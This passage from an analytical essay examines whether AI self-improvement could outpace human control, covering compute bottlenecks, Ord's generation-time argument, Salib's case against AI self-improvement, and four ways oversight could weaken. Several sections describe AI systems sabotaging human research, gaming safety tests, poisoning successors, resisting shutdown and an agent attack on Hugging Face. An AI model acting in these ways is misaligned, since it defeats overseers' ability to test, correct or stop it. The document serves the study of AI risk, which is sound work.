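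Their alternative calculation counts the experiments each company could run near the scale of its best models, because experiments may have to grow with the largest models to be useful. Whitfill and Wu estimated this number by dividing the company's research compute by the compute it used for training. This method puts σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra large experiments.

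An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while a company's largest training run and its research compute both grow a thousandfold and its staff grows tenfold. Research compute per employee has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in price, so σ is 2. But an experiment as big as the largest training run now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only a tenth as many of them per employee. Experiments per employee have fallen tenfold in response to a 100-fold rise in price, so σ is 0.5. Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be.

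The data can't settle this because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, which is a serious weakness in a calculation about large experiments. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute for experiments, which would make research compute nine times training compute. A different ratio wouldn't affect the results if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

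Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, asks more directly whether the most important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, AI researchers could test many ideas with little compute and try only the best at full scale. If they don't, more efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because a company that still used the same share of its chips for its largest run could do no more experiments of that size than before. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and that more research might improve these methods. This makes a σ near zero hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out a bottleneck strong enough to matter.

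Compute also won't stay fixed in practice. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort can't exceed some fixed multiple of the available compute, that limit also rises about 3.3-fold a year, at least until power or money runs short.

### Data that takes time to exist

A shortage of data could also slow AI progress. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, new internet text will probably appear too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress. Human experts may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are. The main alternative is to have systems practice on tasks where a verifier can check the results. This suits AI research well because an agent can change training code, run it, and see whether the model learns faster.

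Research in many other subjects has to wait for events in the world. Nobody can know whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years until five years have passed. A better researcher could choose a more promising drug or design a trial that needs fewer patients, but measuring five-year survival would still take five years. A lack of real-world data is therefore more likely to hold back progress in medicine than in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

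### Tasks that still need people

Some parts of AI research may resist automation for years. Suppose that people still have to do a share u of the work at their usual speed, while AI does the rest s times as fast. If none of the work can overlap, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

Even a small value of u makes a large difference:

| Share that people still do | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
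|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people do 10% of the work, making AI 100 times as fast rather than 10 times increases the overall speed-up only from 5.3 to 9.2 times. Once AI is 100 times as fast, automating half of the remaining human work would increase the overall speed-up more than making AI infinitely fast.

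*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model that separates efficiency, the research output that a unit of compute produces on automated tasks, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Gains in efficiency are equivalent to adding more automated researchers, whereas gains in capability reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper criticizes the standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

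The limit is less of an obstacle if the human share keeps shrinking. If people do 10% of the work today and AI takes over half of their remaining share every six months, the greatest possible speed-up starts at 10 times and doubles every six months, reaching 160 times after two years. People would still be needed for some of the work at every point, but that would not hold progress to any fixed speed.

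Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, studied this possibility in a model with several areas of research. Progress in one area makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback effects together are stronger than diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Adding bottlenecks did not change the conclusion, provided that automation advanced quickly enough.

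The model has several areas because two loops, such as software and chips, can accelerate together even if neither could alone. For software to keep growing at a steady percentage rate, 10% better software has to make further improvements 10% larger. Suppose it makes them only 6% larger, so that software alone would slow down. Suppose also that 10% better chips make software improvements another 5% larger, and that the same figures hold for chips. If both are 10% better, improvements in both are about 11% larger, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

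This is a good answer to the claim that any remaining bottleneck must stop an explosion. But the simulation starts from full automation of software research, which is itself disputed, and the result with bottlenecks depends on automation being fast enough. The model gives the required speed but doesn't show that automation will reach it.

### Software, chips and factories

Each feedback loop also has its own delay. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish a software loop, in which AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, from two hardware loops. In one, AI designs better chips. In the other, AI and robots build more of them, which includes mining the raw materials and constructing the factories. The paper gives rough odds that each loop, once AI had automated it, could sustain accelerating progress by itself, and estimates how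 much each could increase effective compute before reaching physical limits:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit out factories and make a new stock of chips | 65% | A further million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | A further 100,000-fold on Earth |

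A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the chips already in use takes much longer. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling roughly every twelve months, so Davidson and his co-authors estimate that the industry needs about a year to make as many chips as already exist.

In this analysis, the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. A robot workforce that doubles in size can build twice as much, including more robots, and better designs would raise output further. Progress in algorithms is less certain to accelerate, because doubling the number of researchers may less than double efficiency. If software progress faded, there would still be about a 75% chance that software and better chips together would accelerate, and about a 90% chance that all the loops together would. These figures are subjective estimates, and they leave out regulation,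 conflict and other human obstacles.

The differences in timing matter for premise 4. An acceleration in software could happen inside existing data centres, with a new model every few months. One that depended on new factories would take years and need suppliers in several countries, so people would have more time to notice it and more places to stop it.

### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter cycles

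Even the software loop takes time to complete. Additional researchers can do more work in parallel, but they can't start a step before the steps it depends on are finished. If a discovery requires ten one-week experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, it takes at least ten weeks whether the company has a hundred researchers or a million.

Ord shows that delays of this kind change the mathematics. Real feedback comes in steps, whereas the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain speeding up research immediately. If a microphone stands 30 metres from the speaker it feeds, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, and the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are usually too short to matter, but a step in AI development can take months. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time".

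If every generation takes three months, only a finite number of generations will have passed by any given date. Each adds a finite amount to the system's capability, so capability is still finite on that date, however quickly the gains grow. Growth can nevertheless be faster than exponential. If the first generation doubles capability, the second multiplies it by four and the third by sixteen, the doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to three weeks, and it keeps falling towards zero if this pattern continues. The argument also holds if generations get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

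Infinite growth by a finite date therefore requires infinitely many generations before that date, so generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total to stay finite. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the ancient Greek philosopher who asked how anyone can complete infinitely many steps. If the nth generation takes 12/n months, the generations take 12 months, then 6, then 4, and so on. A hundred of them take 62 months, ten thousand take 117 months, and the total grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity at a finite date. If the nth generation takes 12/n² months instead, any number of generations fits into less than 20 months.

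The gains from each generation must also add up to more than any limit, but they don't have to grow. If infinitely many generations fit into 20 months and each adds one unit, capability reaches infinity in that time. Writing Tₙ for the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ for the gain it brings, Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

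Even enormous gains per generation can't produce singular growth if the time between generations shrinks too slowly. Singular growth is therefore much harder under Ord's theorem than in the continuous models, where r above 1 is enough.

Ord recounts a case that meets both requirements, described in 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Computing speeds had been doubling every two years, and Solomonoff supposed that AI took over the work of doubling them. Each time the computers became twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them would need only half as long for the next doubling. Successive doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years, 0.25 years and so on, so computing speed would become infinite after 4 years.

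Followed far enough, the series becomes absurd. The twentieth doubling takes two minutes, and nobody can design, manufacture and install new chips in two minutes. So suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, about the length of a large training run:

| Increase in speed | Solomonoff's series | With a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (4 doublings) | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
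| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | A day and a half before the end of year 4 | 5.25 years |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | Two minutes before the end of year 4 | 7.75 years |
| Infinite | 4 years | Never |

Growth no longer becomes infinite, but speed still increases sixteenfold every year. A million-fold increase takes four years longer to reach, which would give people more time to respond, but growth would not stop at a safe level.

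If algorithmic efficiency grew sixteenfold a year, AI progress would be less than twice as fast as it is now. Cunningham and colleagues associate one doubling of efficiency, or of training compute, with about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows as quickly as the stock of chips, the index rises by about 15 points a year. With sixteenfold efficiency growth and the same growth in compute, it would rise by about 26.

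A three-month generation could bring much more than one doubling, though. If each generation were four times as efficient as the last, efficiency would grow 256-fold a year, and if each were ten times as efficient, 10,000-fold. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate would cut the doubling time of efficiency from 4.5 months to about two weeks. To keep that pace with a new generation every three months, each would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the one before. That would be a very large gain for a single generation, so an acceleration on this scale probably needs shorter cycles as well.

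Chan and colleagues mention two ways to shorten improvement cycles. Developers can keep improving the same model after pretraining, and more efficient training reaches a given capability in less time. They say it is unclear how far either can go. Ord doubts that the fastest loops, such as an agent rewriting its surrounding program within seconds, would achieve much alone. He expects the improvements to run out if the model inside stays the same.

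Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, and he sketches what growth might look like if each generation brought the same percentage gain. At first, progress is exponential, at a pace set by human research. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then levels off as the system approaches some ceiling. He suggests that governments consider requiring companies to report how long their generations take, which would show outsiders how close they were to the minimum.

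Reaching infinity on some scale would not necessarily mean much either. Ord gives the example of measuring a system by the average time it works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at one kind of task, this figure goes to infinity, but its share of correct answers only rises to 100%, and it may still be poor at everything else.

### Environment, data and hardware as ceilings

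Some critics think growth would level off early because intelligence depends on more than the design of a mind. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmark, argued this in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that any intelligence is specialised for a particular body and environment, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also argued that people owe most of their abilities to civilisation, through language, books, tools and the work of others, so even a very good brain would achieve very little if it grew up outside human society. Chollet concluded that a system can't become much more intelligent by improving its own design unless its environment improves too.

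Yudkowsky replied that an AI system only needs to do well in the actual world, where the same regularities turn up in many different places, and not in every possible world. Another answer is that AI systems build on civilisation from the start, because pretraining gives them much of what people have written down and companies give them computers, research tools and other agents to work with. Chollet is right that a lone genius depends on a society, but millions of automated researchers sharing their results would be more like a society, and they could improve their own tools and surroundings.

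His argument is stronger where progress depends on the physical world. A virtual laboratory for AI research can run as fast as its chips allow, but a system learning about soil, surgery or politics would have to wait for events to unfold. The environment might therefore limit some abilities much earlier than others.

Sebastian Benthall gave a more formal argument in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also from 2017. He examined Bostrom's claim that recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, might be low. He focused on prediction because any system that pursues goals in the world must predict the effects of its actions. In a Bayesian model, a reasoner assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates those probabilities as data arrives. Once it does this correctly, rewriting its own code can't improve its predictions much, and it needs more data or hardware instead. He concluded that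 policymakers should worry less about self-modification and more about who can gather and store data.

For example, after 100 tosses of a coin, an estimate of how often it lands heads has a typical error of five percentage points. Reducing that error to half a point takes 10,000 tosses, and a cleverer statistician can't do it with fewer.

Benthall's limit is real, but present-day systems appear to be far from getting everything they can from their data. The 700-fold gain in efficiency since GPT-2 came from better algorithms, and children learn to speak from far less language than a model reads in pretraining. The limit also applies only to a system that can modify nothing but itself. A system that can buy chips or run experiments can get more hardware and data, so Benthall's argument is partly a reason for people to keep control of both.

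Ord accepts that there are ceilings of many kinds, including limits on training data, silicon chips and neural networks as a design, and says an explosion might stop well short of the best possible intelligence. But a ceiling would protect human control only if it were low enough. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that software improvements alone could bring about four more advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 before they reached physical limits, though such estimates are speculative.

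### Faster than people can respond

Premise 4 compares the speed of AI progress with the speed at which people can respond. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. If a safeguard takes two years and efficiency triples each year, the systems it must handle will be nine times as efficient as those that existed when work on it began. If efficiency grows sixteenfold each year, they will be 256 times as efficient. Growth in both cases is exponential and does not become infinite at any date.

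People might also keep up with AI progress in some fields and fall far behind in others. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up defence as well as attack, so the two may keep pace. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

A bottleneck can defeat premise 4 only if it holds progress close to the speed of human response. One that limited the acceleration to a factor of ten would rule out infinite growth, but two years of progress would still take only about ten weeks. With a limit of 1.5, the same progress would take sixteen months, which would leave people much more time to act. Whitfill and Wu's calculation for large experiments implies a limit at least that tight, but it depends on their assumption that every company kept the same ratio of research to training compute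 for a decade.

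## Whether a system would choose to improve itself

Premise 5 is that a system able to improve itself would do so, either because doing so serves its own goals or because someone told it to. Writers have argued mostly about the system's own goals, although most AI systems that do AI research today do it because someone asked them to.

### Why almost any goal would favour it

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. He started from a system that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Most actions help once, but making its algorithms more efficient or learning faster helps with everything the system does afterwards. A robot built to win chess games would win more of them after such a change.

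Omohundro doubted in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that engineers could prevent a system from improving itself. If they block its access to its own code, the block becomes another obstacle to its goal. If they give it an aversion to changing its code, it could build a separate program to do the improved computation, or add a new layer of software and change only that.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

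Bostrom argues that an agent's reason to seek greater intelligence depends on its situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and improvement takes time and computing power. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then, having less need for its brain, digests part of it. The motive to improve is strongest when an agent's goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, able to shape the future as it prefers.

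*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page accompanying a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will". A more cautious claim is that this depends on how much self-improvement would help the system achieve its goal. A system whose only goal is to book a flight has little to gain from redesigning itself first, whereas one whose goal is to cure every disease has much to gain.

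### Salib's case for restraint

Omohundro thought self-improvement was risky for the system itself, because a change that subtly altered its goals would make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. An agent that loved books might end up burning them. He still expected systems to improve themselves after studying themselves closely. The law professor Peter Salib (2023) argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most systems would have good reason not to.

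Salib dated his first version 11 May 2023, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published the paper in May 2024. In August 2026 the research organisation LawAI posted a copy of *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Its front page still gives the 2024 date, and it adds no new argument and no evidence from newer systems. Good had made the basic point in 1962 with his remark about a selfish machine. Salib found only one earlier academic paper on the question, by the economist Joshua Gans, and worked out the argument in much more detail. It runs roughly as follows:

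1. Any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a more capable successor might not share its maker's goals.
2. Whatever its goals, the successor would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, which could threaten its maker.
3. Alignment, or making sure that a system has the goals its maker intends, is about as hard for an AI system as for people.
4. A system able to improve itself would probably recognise this danger before it could solve alignment.
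5. Systems that wanted to refrain could cooperate to stop one another from going ahead.

Salib concludes that self-improvement is somewhat unlikely even once it becomes possible. He describes systems as fearing and wanting things, but notes that his argument only requires them to act as if they did. His first two premises come from the standard case that AI endangers humanity. Someone who rejects them need not accept his conclusion, but also loses much of the usual reason to worry about self-improving AI.

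The third premise is less obvious, because an AI system seems able to copy its objective straight into its successor, whereas human goals are hard to state. Salib imagines a system built to make paper clips. If its objective counts only the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that objective will count only its own, and the two will compete for metal. They could avoid this by sharing a single objective, or the system could retrain itself instead of building a successor.

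An improved version of a system might have different goals from the original, because training doesn't reliably produce a system that pursues its stated objective. The system can instead learn to pursue something that merely accompanied success in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In one experiment Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world where there were always fewer keys than chests. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

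A system built to make paper clips might have come to value bending metal. A successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. It would make more paper clips, but by the original's goals it would only be a rival that used up metal without bending it. The original also could not copy its real goals into the successor without first learning to read them from the billions of weights they are spread across.

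Readers of a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, pointed out that many upgrades would leave a system's goals alone. It could run on faster processors, consult a search engine, or make copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib replied that such upgrades are less risky but also less likely to transform what the system can do, and that a very large increase in speed might itself change the system's priorities. The first part of his reply is doubtful, because in the standard growth model running more copies counts as progress, and the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark scores without changing any weights.

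Another reader suggested making small changes and undoing any that went wrong. Salib answered that a system whose goals had already shifted would want to keep the new ones. The original system could test a modified copy in isolation before adopting the change, but a copy with different goals might behave well until the test was over.

### Which ability comes first

Premise 4 depends on the order in which a system acquires the ability to improve itself, the ability to see the risk in doing so, and the ability to align a successor. Salib goes through the six possible orders and gives each a provisional danger rating:

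| Order | What the system does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

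He thinks easier problems usually get solved first, and that recognizing the risk of self-improvement is easier than achieving self-improvement or alignment. To recognize the risk, a system needs only to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must also be good at machine-learning research. Alignment comes last because aligned systems are a rare kind of capable system. He adds that most people can follow the argument about risk, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. At the time, GPT-4 could explain the risk but didn't seem very good at machine-learning research.

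Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, some of the dangerous orderings would become likely, but people would probably also solve alignment soon.

Salib's argument is weakest in assuming that a system that sees a risk will act on it. The language models inside the Darwin Gödel Machine could probably have explained his argument if asked, yet the agents kept rewriting their code. Salib himself observes that people also understand the danger of building more capable AI and build it anyway.

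The pause might also be short. Salib warns that people could waste it by running millions of human-level systems and letting them coordinate, since together they might amount to a superintelligence. The companies are moving toward doing this, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI already has enough compute.

Salib suggests that AI systems could cooperate by showing one another their code or by inferring a copy's plans from their own. Showing code helps only if the other system can understand it, which Salib concedes may be hard. Cooperation might also be easier at first because there might be very few capable systems, but their number would grow as rival companies trained their own. The systems might even sabotage human research by corrupting data or planting bugs, to stop people from building something more dangerous.

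### Trusting a smarter successor

A system can't check a smarter successor by predicting everything it will do. A chess player who could predict a grandmaster's every move would already play like a grandmaster. The system has to base its trust on something more general, such as how the successor makes decisions. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) studies how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

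Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, the agents rely on proof, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits what they can prove.

Suppose agent A controls the valves on a water tank. It opens a valve only if it can prove, in a formal logic called T, that the tank won't overflow. Agent A designs agent B, which follows the same rule and uses the same logic but thinks much faster. Agent A will switch B on only if it can prove in T that B will never let the tank overflow.

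A knows that B will open a valve only after proving in T that this is safe. To conclude from this that opening the valve is safe, A has to prove in T that whatever T proves about the valves is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T can already prove. A can therefore certify B's decision to open a particular valve only if T can prove that opening it is safe, and A would have to find that proof itself. A would end up doing all of B's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building B.

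The false statement 1 = 2 shows why. If T could prove "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it could combine this with its proof that 1 is not 2 and conclude that it never proves 1 = 2. It would then have proved itself free of contradictions. Gödel showed that a system rich enough for arithmetic can do this only if it contains a contradiction.

A could give B a weaker logic that T can prove sound. But B would then have to give its own successor an even weaker logic, so each generation could prove less than the one before. The difficulty arises even though nothing is wrong with B.

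Agents that reason with probabilities escape Löb's theorem, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results for such agents. In the simplest, an agent starts by choosing a complete plan that covers every situation it might meet. If outcomes depend only on what the agent does, not on how it is built, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because another plan produces the same behaviour without the modification. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has done all its thinking beforehand, so it has no later, smarter self to trust.

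They also consider an agent that decides one situation at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that its other choice is green is less than one in three, it will press red, although pressing green twice would pay more. To show that this agent would not prefer to modify itself, they have to assume that such failures never arise. They call the faith in its own decisions that this assumption requires "bold and unjustifiable".

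The mathematics therefore doesn't show that a system would choose not to improve itself. It would stop only a system that required proof before acting, and current neural networks don't. But there is no good theory of when to trust a smarter successor, which supports Salib's claim that alignment would be hard for AI systems too.

### When the risk is worth taking

A system that can't be certain about its successor might still take the chance. Suppose that it would achieve one unit of its goal if it stayed as it was and remained in operation, which has probability s. A successor with the same goal would achieve m units, and one with a different goal would achieve none. If the successor shares the goal with probability q, a system that maximises its expected results will improve itself when

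qm > s

If the system is sure to remain in operation, s is 1. A successor that could achieve ten times as much is then worth building if q is above 10%. But a system that already achieves 95% of what its goal allows can gain very little from a successor, so q would have to be above 95%. Salib's argument is therefore much stronger for systems with modest goals than for those with the unbounded goals that worried Bostrom. The formula leaves out the possibility that a hostile successor would be worse than none, which would favour restraint.

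A system that had solved alignment for itself could set q close to 1 and improve itself whenever it had anything to gain. Salib accepts this and adds that such a system might gladly let a perfectly aligned successor replace it. But the successor would share the system's goals, which might not be the goals people wanted.

Salib's reason to refrain from self-improvement doesn't apply to a system that doesn't care about preserving its goals. People can have a similar attitude. Bostrom points out that they decide to have children while expecting parenthood to change what they value. A system that cared only about its current task might also not care what its successor valued, although it would have less reason to invest in long-term improvement. Even if most systems were cautious, a few careless ones could improve themselves and become the most capable.

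The risk of replacement lowers s, the system's chance of remaining in operation. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models when they develop better ones, and treats this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. It could equally be a reason for them to improve themselves sooner. If a system had only a 10% chance of surviving the year, even the one with the modest goal would improve itself at a q of about 10%, provided that its successor could expect to remain in operation.

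### Improvement on instruction

Developers can also tell a system to improve AI, as the leading companies already do. Salib sets most of this case aside. In a footnote, he grants that people might use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger, but not self-improvement in his sense. That is fair in a reply to Omohundro and Bostrom, who wrote about systems that pursue their own goals. But the companies use general systems that can discuss their own goals and Salib's argument, and those systems do AI research when asked.

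A system that follows instructions doesn't need a motive to improve itself. It can design a better training method for the same reason it fixes a bug on request. The instruction also removes the conflict Salib describes if the system's aim is to produce the better model its developers asked for, because a successor with different goals doesn't defeat that aim unless the instruction specifies the successor's goals. Developers still have to decide whether to trust the new model, and they may miss flaws that pass from one version to the next.

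Salib's argument would still matter if the system also had its own goals and valued them more than the task. The system could do the research badly on purpose, and its developers might see only disappointing results.

A system with no wish to grow could still have a high degree of self-direction if people order it to improve. In Omohundro's account, the system has a reason to grow and also chooses how. When people give the order, they supply the reason, but the system may still choose how to grow. An order to test ten listed training settings leaves it almost nothing to decide, while an order to make the next model as good as possible could leave it all five decisions in the learning agenda.

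Developers have practical reasons to leave more of these choices to the system. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that current self-improvement methods are often rigid and don't carry over well to new kinds of task. They want agents that can evaluate and adapt their own ways of learning, which would make the agents more self-directed whether or not they had any ambitions.

The term "self-improvement" also applies more loosely when a model helps train its successor. The model may gain nothing from this, and its developer may retire it soon afterwards. Capability grows across a line of models, and each model only needs to do its part of the work.

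Premise 5 is therefore easy to satisfy as long as companies keep ordering their systems to improve themselves. But people could stop a system that improves itself on instruction by withdrawing the order, whereas Omohundro's self-motivated system would resist being stopped. Withdrawing the order would work only if every competing company did so and the systems obeyed.

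## From self-directed growth to loss of control

People could still correct, limit and stop a system that satisfies the first five premises. Premise 6 is that the limits engineers set no longer hold past the threshold. Self-direction would not affect all six of those limits in the same way.

### Which limits would pass to the system

Control of the objective would pass almost completely to the system. People might still give the overall order, such as to make the next model as capable as possible. But a training run needs much more detail, including a score for each answer, a penalty for each kind of misbehaviour, and a rule for weighing these against each other. By writing these details, the system would decide what the order means in practice.

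Control over training data would also shift to AI systems, since they already write some of their own. People could still filter the data, but with billions of examples, they could reject only what the filter caught.

An AI system could design the next model's architecture, but the design takes effect only when a large training run starts, which gives people a natural point to approve or refuse it. The program that surrounds a model has no such point, and an agent can rewrite it in minutes.

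Even if a system directed all its own learning, safety staff could still test it and decide whether to release it. But their tests might no longer be reliable, because a system much more capable than its testers might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

A self-directing system would decide how to divide its compute among experiments, since that is part of the learning agenda. Enlarging the supply requires signing contracts, building data centres and connecting them to the grid, all of which people would still control. The system could get more out of the chips it had, but it could not add chips without human help or theft.

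People also decide what an AI system can access, but software enforces those decisions, and AI systems now write much of the software at the leading companies. This limit on access failed well before full automation when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Control over the objective, data and architecture would therefore pass to the system more or less by definition, because directing one's own learning mostly means setting them. People could still keep the formal right to decide on tests, the total supply of compute, and access. If they could also use that right well, premise 6 would be false, so the premise needs some further reason why they couldn't.

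### Four ways control could weaken

Engineers find many faults by accident, for example when someone fixing a training run sees an odd answer in the logs and looks into it. Chan and colleagues warn that as people take less part in AI research, they could lose both the opportunities to find problems and the expertise to recognise them. Suppose a fault becomes visible once in every 200 hours of work, and an experienced engineer notices half of these faults. A team working 1,000 hours a week finds two or three a week. If agents take over most of the work and people put in only 50 hours a week, they find one every two months, even if they are as skilled as before. After a few years they probably wouldn't be, because people learn research by doing it, and a company that no longer needs junior researchers would stop training people for senior roles.

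A company could slow this loss by paying staff to repeat some of the agents' work, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. That would cost money every week and seldom produce a visible benefit.

Reviews also take time, and faster development doesn't by itself shorten them. Suppose a safety review takes four weeks. If the company produces a new version every twelve weeks, the reviewers finish eight weeks before the next one appears, and their findings can still change it. If a new version appears every week, their verdict on version 1 arrives at the same time as version 5. By then, version 1 may have helped to build versions 2 through 5. A single team that reviews one version at a time would examine only versions 1, 5, 9 and so on, a quarter of the total. Four teams could cover every version, but each verdict would still come four versions late.

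The company could instead refuse to start on a new version until the review of the last one was complete. Whether it would do so depends on what it gives up:

| | A version every 12 weeks | A version every week |
|---|---|---|
| Versions per year without waiting | 4.3 | 52 |
| Versions per year with a four-week wait | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| Share of versions given up | 25% | 80% |

As an AI system improves faster, human review becomes more necessary but also holds up more progress. A company with close rivals would therefore be most tempted to skip review when progress was fastest.

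Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's efforts to understand what is happening. Larger jumps in capability between releases would also prevent society from learning from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. AI could speed up safety research too, as Chan and colleagues point out, but it seems much less likely to make board meetings or court cases ten times faster.

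Even a careful review may come too late if a flaw has already spread. A model that writes training data or grades answers for its successor can accidentally pass on its mistakes. Chan and colleagues also consider deliberate sabotage, in which a misaligned system "poisons" the development of later ones. Ord notes that a single such system could corrupt all its successors. A system that tried to pass on its exact aims would face the successor-trust problem Salib described, but it could do a good deal of damage without passing them on exactly.

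Suppose each new version has a 2% chance of acquiring a flaw in its aims, and every later version inherits it. If nobody repairs these flaws, the chance that the latest version is flawed at the end of a year is 8% with four versions a year and 65% with 52. If reviewers find and remove an existing flaw in one version out of five, the share of flawed versions settles at about 9%. If they do so in only one out of fifty, it settles at 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the loss of expertise and time would make inherited flaws more dangerous. Engineers could also return to an older version they trusted, if they had kept one and were willing to lose the gains made since.

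People who can't keep up with AI output will probably ask AI systems to check it. OpenAI's computers could produce an estimated ten trillion tokens a day, or about 7.5 trillion words, and it would take about 60 million people working full time to read them. Nobody has to read everything, but there are many suspicious cases. According to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most had caused no known harm. Spending one hour on each of 20,000 incidents would occupy ten people for a year.

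Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved problem and say recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. One reason to doubt such oversight is that AI checkers may miss the same faults. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three, but if they are copies of the same model and miss the same faults, one in ten does. Models trained by similar methods on similar text probably fall somewhere in between. Planting known faults and counting how many the checkers find is a useful test, but it covers only the kinds of fault that people can think of.

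Speed, volume and convenience are enough to drive all four of these mechanisms, even if the system has no goal of escaping human control. The evidence for them is mostly such reasoning rather than measurement, and a company could counter each of them by spending more money or moving more slowly.

### The power supply and the chips

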